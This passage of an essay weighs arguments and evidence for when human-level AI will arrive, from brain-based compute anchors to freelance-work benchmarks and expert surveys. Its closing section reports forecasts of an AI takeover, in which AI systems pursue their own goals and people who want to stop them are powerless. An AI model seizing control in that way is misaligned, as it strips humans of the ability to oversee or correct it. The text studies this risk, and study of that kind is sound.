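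Finally, AI has much more money than fusion. The American government's fusion science program had a budget of $790 million in the 2025 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service, and about 30% of its spending in recent years went to ITER. At $30,000 each, the chips alone for a single cluster of 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, nearly four times that budget. Money speeds up work when researchers know what to buy. It helped Langley less. He had a $50,000 government grant, but the Wrights flew first and reckoned that they had spent under $1,000.

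Together, these differences make a good case that AI should progress faster than fusion. But none of them follows from the fact that the brain is physical, so a person who uses them is making a different argument, about information, computing trends, engineering and investment.

### How far an existence proof moves a forecast

A small calculation shows why better evidence for possibility adds so little to a forecast. Suppose somebody gives human-level machines a 0.80 probability of being possible, and a 0.30 chance of arriving within thirty years if they are possible. (Both figures are invented.) The forecast is then

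0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24

Now suppose that new evidence about the brain removes nearly all the doubt about whether such machines are possible, raising the first probability to 0.99:

0.99 × 0.30 ≈ 0.30

The forecast has risen by only six percentage points, and even raising the first figure to 1 would not take it above 0.30. If better training methods had instead raised the second figure to 0.60 and left the first unchanged, the forecast would have doubled to 0.48.

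The same is true of the six-premise calculation. Its latest product was 52%, and becoming certain that the brain is physical and that its cognitive performance is computable would raise this only to 55%, so refuting dualism would hardly change the estimated date.

Some evidence affects both the probability that human-level machines are possible and the probability that they are close. A working emulation of a mouse, for example, would raise both. The existence of brains doesn't suggest that such machines are close. Similarly, nobody doubts that fusion is possible, and all the disagreement about fusion power is over how soon it will arrive.

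Epoch AI describes Cotra as treating the brain as a "proof of concept" that a certain amount of computation is enough to train a general intelligence. If that inference holds, it affects estimates of when human-level machines will arrive. But estimating effort from biology can go badly wrong, as it did with flight. In October 1903, ten weeks before the Wrights flew, a New York Times editorial reasoned from the time evolution might take to produce wings, and suggested that a practical flying machine could be between one million and ten million years away.

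### The same argument in other years

The brain was just as physical in 1950 as it is now. If that fact alone were enough to infer that human-level machines will arrive within thirty years, people could have made the same inference in 1950, and they would have been wrong by 1980. Physicalism alone therefore can't show that human-level machines will arrive in the thirty years after 2026. The argument needs another premise that is true now but was false in 1950.

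Growth in computing power is an obvious and legitimate answer to the question "why now?" A computer of 1950 performed roughly a thousand operations a second, and one H100 chip performs a trillion times as many. But earlier forecasters gave the same answer, and several of the dates they predicted have passed.

Yudkowsky makes a general complaint about AI forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, citing Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years after it is made. Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2052, fits closely. In Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue, a defender of the report replies that a sound method might point to about 2050 regardless of the year it was used, and that 2020 just happened to be thirty years earlier.

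The evidence for Platt's law is mixed. *Biological Anchors* says that Matthew Barnett, a researcher, fitted a line to past forecasts. The line implied that a forecast made in Cotra's time should have pointed to a date more than thirty years away. When he excluded predictions of dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the line looked more like Platt's law and the median forecast was 25 years away. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky also denied that comparing the report with earlier attempts did much to undermine it.

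The imaginary defender's reply suggests a better check, running the same method from an earlier year to see whether the predicted date changes. This check uses Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain and assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months. Starting from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, the formula gives a date around the beginning of 2022. Starting from Roadrunner in 2008, it gives 2018. Moving the starting point forward by more than ten years therefore made the predicted date earlier by less than four years. If the forecast were always thirty years away, the predicted date would have moved later by as much as the starting point did.

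Hardware forecasts can therefore pass this test, though physicalism alone fails it. The test works for hardware because people can measure how fast a computer is and how much faster it needs to be, but they have no similar way to measure how much of the software is missing. A defender who expects human-level AI in this period because of better hardware still has to explain why the software should arrive in the same period.

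### Spaceships as big as the Moon

A trend can also be real but have little to do with the goal. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist decides that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. The scientist puts the Moon's diameter at 350,000 metres, which is about ten times too small. Ships passed 100 metres in length in about 1843 and 200 metres in 1858, when the Great Eastern was launched. Their length therefore doubled in 15 years, but the scientist suspects that the Great Eastern is unusual and assumes that each doubling takes 18.

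350,000 ÷ 200 = 1,750, or about 10.8 doublings

10.8 × 18 years ≈ 194 years

This gives 2052, Cotra's median. Alexander cheerfully admits to fudging the figures to get it.

A forecast of space travel based on the length of ships fails because making a ship longer doesn't bring it any closer to space. To separate the two cases, a defender of hardware forecasts needs the premise that more computing power makes AI better. This premise is the strongest part of the defence, because researchers have repeatedly found that larger networks trained with more computation perform better.

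Karnofsky used this kind of difference to answer Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's 20 watts. He said he would take a forecast based on electrical power seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power for computing, if it reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation came much closer to meeting conditions like these, and he wanted to use the result as only one piece of evidence for a forecast.

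According to Alexander, Cotra's own defence is that computing power and know-how can replace each other. A programmer who knew nothing about Go strategy could in theory write a perfect player by having it search every possible continuation. In the same way, somebody with no idea how to make a machine think could repeat evolution. Better methods then only reduce the computing power needed for something that was already possible, and a forecast can count them as algorithmic progress.

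Alexander gives the Victorian scientist a good answer: in theory, people could already reach space by standing the ship on its end and climbing it. Using computing power in place of know-how helps only when the amount of computation needed is feasible. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so nobody will ever search them all. The defence shows that some method would work with enough computation, but it doesn't show that anyone will find one that needs a feasible amount.

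Yudkowsky applied the test to the claim that methods improve at a steady rate. If the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, methods became around 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should then have been able to match the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power, which is almost certainly false. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a similar objection, asking whether any amount of computing power would let a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that used simple rules to turn users' sentences into questions, compete with GPT-3.

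Mark Xu, another researcher, replied that each method works well only within a certain range of computation. An old method and a new one may perform similarly up to some amount of computation, but beyond that only the new one keeps improving much. New methods matter largely because they let engineers use much more computing power.

Paul Christiano's figures for chess fit this account. With modern methods, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner. With modern hardware, the winner's performance would have cost well over 1,000 times less. By that measure, hardware contributed more. But software looked much more important when Christiano considered what it would take to reach the standard of 2015, because people basically couldn't scale the old methods up that far.

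A forecaster who accepts Xu's reply must assume that researchers will keep finding new methods as the old ones run out. Carl Shulman argued that they generally do, because cheap computing lets them run the experiments that lead to new methods. The history of deep learning supports him. Still, this is an empirical claim about researchers that belongs under the software premise, and extrapolating chip prices doesn't establish it.

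### Growth without end

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander restates the blogger nostalgebraist's objection that Cotra's model is "a wrapper for an assumption that Moore's Law will continue indefinitely". Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computing keeps getting cheaper forever, somebody will eventually be able to afford AI, even by an absurd method such as simulating hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution.

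Exponential growth at any steady rate reaches every finite target, however large, in a finite number of years. An argument that assumes endless growth therefore can't fail, whatever the brain is like.

The same reasoning leads to absurd conclusions in other subjects. Henri Desgrange cycled 35.3 kilometres in an hour in 1893, and Filippo Ganna cycled 56.8 in 2022, an improvement of about 0.37% a year. If that rate continued, cyclists would exceed the speed of sound around 2860.

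The argument also leads to absurd conclusions about computers. One critic of the evolution anchor supposed that engineers would have to simulate the Earth molecule by molecule, which would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. If the largest training run of 2026 used 10²⁶ FLOP and the figure grew 2.5-fold every year, a run could reach 10⁶⁰ in 85 years. But even if each operation erased just one bit, at the lowest energy that Landauer's principle allows at body temperature, that run would use as much energy as the Sun gives out in about 250,000 years. Computing with almost no erasures might avoid that limit, but nobody knows how to do it on anything like this scale.

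Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions. Cotra's also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth first, but that doesn't make it merely a restatement of that assumption. If computing does keep improving, her model calculates when it will have improved enough. He adds that AGI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the objection won't matter much.

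The reply is right about what the model does. Cotra also didn't assume endless growth, because she limited how far prices could fall and how much anyone would spend. If computers never get cheaper, her model still gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100, because methods continue to improve. With her own price assumptions, the chance is 78%. A model that merely restated endless growth would give 100%, but hers gives only 88% even with unlimited computing power, presumably because she reserved some probability for requirements higher than any of her anchors.

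But the comparison with a meteor makes the assumption look safer than it is, because large meteors are very rare and exponential trends often end. The clock speed of ordinary processors rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004 but had not doubled again twenty years later. Chipmakers kept improving performance, mainly by making processors do more things at once, but a forecaster who had extrapolated clock speed alone would have been badly wrong.

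To keep the argument from proving too much, a defender should say how much more growth it needs and compare that with how much seems likely. After rough adjustments for better methods, the models of 2026 fall short of Cotra's central training requirement by a factor of 6,000 to 400,000. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes seven to ten years. Assuming that growth will last that long is demanding, but far more modest than assuming endless growth.

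The shorter the period of growth, however, the more the argument depends on software. With unlimited computing power, engineers could try every program of a given length and keep the best, so they would hardly need to understand anything. They couldn't come close to doing that with 400,000 times as much effective compute, so they would need a method that works at that scale, and the growth of computing doesn't guarantee that one exists.

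Alexander concedes that nostalgebraist was "spiritually correct" that a model with many parts can still depend mainly on one or two weakly supported inputs. Nostalgebraist had mentioned Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress almost as an aside, but that input turned out to matter most.

### Simulated storms and simulated brains

The last parallel concerns the step from simulating a brain to doing what a brain does. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, a computer can simulate a storm to any desired accuracy, but the simulation won't make anything wet. Searle made this comparison in 1980. If a computer could do whatever a physical process does because it can simulate that process, then simulating a storm would make things wet.

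The premise that cognition produces information again separates the cases. If the original system and its simulation were both behind a wall that only messages could pass through, a customer could get a crossword solved or a contract checked by either, and a simulated chess player would really be playing chess. A farmer who wanted rain couldn't get it, because the message "it is raining" doesn't water crops. A simulated stomach likewise can't digest food.

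The defence works here, and it doesn't depend on the software premise. If a simulation gives the same answers as a person, it has done the cognitive task, which is all human-level AI requires. Work that also needs hands is only a partial exception. A simulated plumber can't mend a pipe, but its decisions could control a robot that does.

The wall doesn't help with consciousness, because the messages would be the same whether or not the simulation had any experience.

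Speed matters more for the argument about dates, because a perfect simulation of a lawyer is nearly useless if it takes a year to read one page. The argument therefore still needs the premise that the computation is practical.

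## What machines with brain-scale computing power can do

The argument from the brain implies that machines with suitable software should be able to do what people do, if human abilities come from computation and modern chips can do about as much of it as a brain does. People can now partly test this prediction. A machine that succeeds at a human task shows that computation is enough for that task, but failure is less informative because the machine may only lack the right software.

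### How much computation a running model uses

A language model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses to produce a token. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and engineers call these the active parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 100 tokens a second therefore needs

2 × 100 billion × 100 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

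This is a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though it falls within his wider range. It also overstates the computing power the model would need to match human speech, because 100 tokens a second is about 75 words a second, faster than anyone talks. At the pace of ordinary speech, roughly four tokens a second, the model would need less than a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure. However, his figure covers everything the brain does, including seeing and keeping the body upright.

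Developers keep the sizes of their most capable models secret, but the sizes of some others are public.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 32 billion, out of 1 trillion | 6 × 10¹² |
| Worked example | 100 billion | 2 × 10¹³ |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024), largest version | 405 billion | 8 × 10¹³ |

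To reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at this speed, a model would need five trillion active parameters. (The figures leave out the work of relating each new token to the earlier ones, which can more than double Llama's total when the text is as long as a novel.)

GPT-3 used over five times as much computation per token as Kimi K2, yet Kimi K2 is far more capable because it was better designed and trained. The amount of computation used to run a model therefore explains little of the gap between weak and strong models.

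A single system can also consist of many models. According to Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model, the model can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, models that each take on part of the job. If every subagent ran at 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a thousand of them would together run at 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 20 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Whether such a system reaches brain scale therefore depends on whether one counts a single model or all of them.

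The running cost is low enough to matter commercially. Anthropic charges $40 for a million tokens of Fable 5.2's output. At 100 tokens a second, an hour's output is 360,000 tokens and costs $14.40, plus a charge for the text the model reads. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had treated a cost below $25 an hour as one of the hard steps to AGI.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's Claude models. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

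A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of them had compiled the code. They used two separate tools to confirm that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and they ran the proof through several checking programs written by different people. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

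*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account of how Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude with expert knowledge over months. The proof therefore shows what a specialist and a machine can do together. The same account contrasts it with 377 results that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI's models produced most of those from a single prompt, so they are better evidence of what a machine can do by itself. Both the proof and the OpenAI results are far beyond the mathematical ability of an average person.

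### What the Remote Labor Index measures

A computer can check a proof, but most paid work has to satisfy a client. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The agent gets a written brief and any files the job requires. Human judges then compare its work with what a professional delivered for the same project and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index is the percentage of projects on which the judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

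The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one that required making a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company from only a recorded voiceover.

The best agent of October 2025 scored 2.5%, or 6 projects. The top score rose to about 4% in February 2026 and 15.8% in July, and in November Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both score about 21%, roughly half as much.

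More time and better tools account for part of the increase. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found that the first agents had only an hour for each project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second model that criticized their drafts. But Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, scored only 17.9%, so much of the latest jump probably comes from the model itself.

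The freelancers had done an average of more than 2,300 hours of paid work on Upwork, and an average person who had never used animation software would fail nearly every project. The index is much stricter in this respect than the definition of human-level AI, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI is 41% of the way to human level.

In other respects the test is easier than ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical labor, a long wait for results or dealing with other people. Brand and Burnham add that the brief contains everything the agent needs to know, whereas an employee has to find out what a client really wants and keep track of company policies. They think that even an agent with a very high score would not automate whole jobs, and that professionals would instead delegate work to it and check the results.

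### Where people still lead

Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on 59% of the projects. In one failure from the Center for AI Safety's July results, the agent had to produce a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a crude model without textures and an attractive AI-generated picture that did not show the model.

Long jobs were no harder for the agents than short ones. In minutes, the July models could finish some digital art and programming jobs that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center for AI Safety said that using ordinary software through its windows and menus was one of the agents' weakest skills. Agents may already be getting better at this, since Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests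 that skill.

People also learn from far less material. A thirteen-year-old has heard something like 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. Once trained, a model can sometimes learn quickly, and can pick up the rules of an unfamiliar game from a page of instructions. The difference is clearer in skills that nobody can teach in a page of instructions, such as driving. A person needs perhaps 50 hours of practice to learn to drive. Waymo's cars had covered 20 million miles on public roads, and billions more in simulation, before the company offered driverless rides to the public in 2020.

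Learning on the job is harder to compare, because the usual tests don't measure it. A new bookkeeper who makes mistakes in the first week still remembers them in the sixth month. The connections in a released language model normally stay fixed, so it relies on notes or on the text still in its context window. Each project in the Remote Labor Index starts from scratch, and none of the results on Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 shows whether the model gets better at one job over several months. An average person does improve over that time, so this may be the most important gap in the evidence about human-level AI.

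The evidence on physical skill comes from simulation. Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test with simulated robots, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Real objects slip, bend and break in ways that a simulator may get wrong, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a robot would clear a table. Human-level AI covers only cognitive tasks, but some forecasts also require physical skill. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the forecasting website Metaculus includes general robotic abilities in its definition of AGI, which could make its forecast later than one for machines that do office work.

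### Whether the machines confirm the argument or replace it

One can take these results as confirmation of the argument. Penrose held that mathematical understanding depends on a process that no program can follow, and a program has now helped to settle a question that defeated mathematicians for 167 years. Suppose somebody thought there was a 5% chance that human cognition includes something uncomputable. If it does, machines as good as today's at mathematics and language were unlikely, say 20% (an invented figure). If it doesn't, they had a 50% chance of existing by now. The updated probability of an uncomputable element is

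(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.50) ≈ 0.02

Doubt about this premise has fallen from 5% to 2%. Because the doubt was already small, the change raises the product of the six premises' probabilities only from 52% to 53%.

Machines now write programs and prove theorems at a price that companies willingly pay, so those abilities can't require an impossible amount of computing power. This supports the premise that the computation is practical, but only for abilities that machines already have. It doesn't cover those they lack, such as learning a job over six months. It also doesn't show that brain-scale computing power was the deciding factor, since the Roadrunner supercomputer already had that much in 2008.

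The other reading is that the argument is no longer needed, because machines already write programs every day and forecasters can extrapolate from measured progress. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model partly follows this approach. It is similar to Cotra's model but has no biological anchors. It estimates the training compute for transformative AI from scaling laws, the measured relation between a model's computation and its performance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the default settings give a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it by 2050. Epoch AI presented these figures as the result of extending past trends, not as its staff's overall opinion.

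The Remote Labor Index allows a cruder extrapolation. The odds that the best agent would succeed on a project rose from about 1 to 39 in October 2025 to about 0.7 to 1 in November 2026, a 27-fold improvement. Another 27-fold improvement over the next 13 months would bring them to 19 to 1, or a score of 95%, by the end of 2027.

This method can fail as the old graphs of computing power did. The last projects may be difficult for reasons that didn't affect the first hundred, and the working conditions can't improve as much again. Even if the extrapolation is right, it predicts only a score on self-contained projects, and somebody still has to judge how far that score is from the abilities of an average person.

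The second reading is better for estimating dates, though, because measured progress is evidence of how fast machines are improving. The brain is still useful as evidence of what machines could do only where they are behind it. It is the only system known to learn a whole range of jobs from a few years' experience, which is a reason to think a machine could too.

### Sceptics about human-like cognition

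Some people accept what the machines do but deny that it shows anything like human thought. Van Rooij and her colleagues call present systems decoys. Other critics call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, meaning programs that string words together without knowing what they mean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the phrase in the title of a blog post, "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis".

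Like Searle's Chinese room, this is not an objection to human-level AI as judged by behavior. Whether machines think as people do has to be settled by other evidence. The uneven results on freelance work suggest that machines don't think as people do, since a person who can write complex software in minutes would usually be able to test a video game.

Sceptics have a stronger argument when they warn against inferring one ability from another. Employers can use an exam to choose an accountant because people who have the skills it tests tend to have the skills it leaves out. Machines don't have to follow that pattern, so a machine's high score may be a poor predictor of how well it will do the job.

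The Center for AI Safety ran into a similar problem when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent. The researchers adjusted the agent until its verdicts on older models matched the success rate of about 3% that human judges had found. On GPT-5.5, which wasn't used in that adjustment, the agent passed 17.9% of the projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. The agent ranked the models in roughly the right order but often accepted work that a client would have refused. A forecast based on tests graded only by a program could therefore be much too early.

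### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and tests their predictions, questioned a panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

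The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by each date is less than even. For example, an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, times a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if so, gives a 40% chance by 2050. Linear interpolation between the published figures puts the experts' overall chance at roughly 48% by 2056, the deadline in the six-premise argument, and at 50% in about 2057. The 2056 figure is close to the argument's illustrative 52%, but the panel's target is much harder than matching an average person, so these answers imply a higher probability for human-level AI.

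The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, the time a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. The median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey also took place half a year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the jump on the Remote Labor Index.

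Paul Christiano, who estimated the brain's capacity from its communication, expects much faster change. He heads the Alignment Research Center, which researches how to keep AI under control, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His estimate assumes nobody slows the work down, so he leaves out the last of the six premises.

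In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world as people do now, and that people who want to stop them are powerless. Constantin (2026) reports his estimate for the coming year in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That estimate is lower than one in three partly because a machine able to overthrow a government might never do so. Neither number is a direct forecast of human-level AI, although a superintelligence of this kind would presumably exceed an average person at most cognitive tasks.

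Christiano thus gives superintelligence by late 2027 a higher chance than the 20% that the median expert's forecast implies for AGI by 2039. Much of this gap comes from disagreement about the speed of progress, but the different definitions widen it. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, does well in every office occupation and costs no more than five times as much as a human worker. A laboratory could have Christiano's superintelligence running privately in 2027, and it would not meet the panel's definition of AGI because it would not be on sale.
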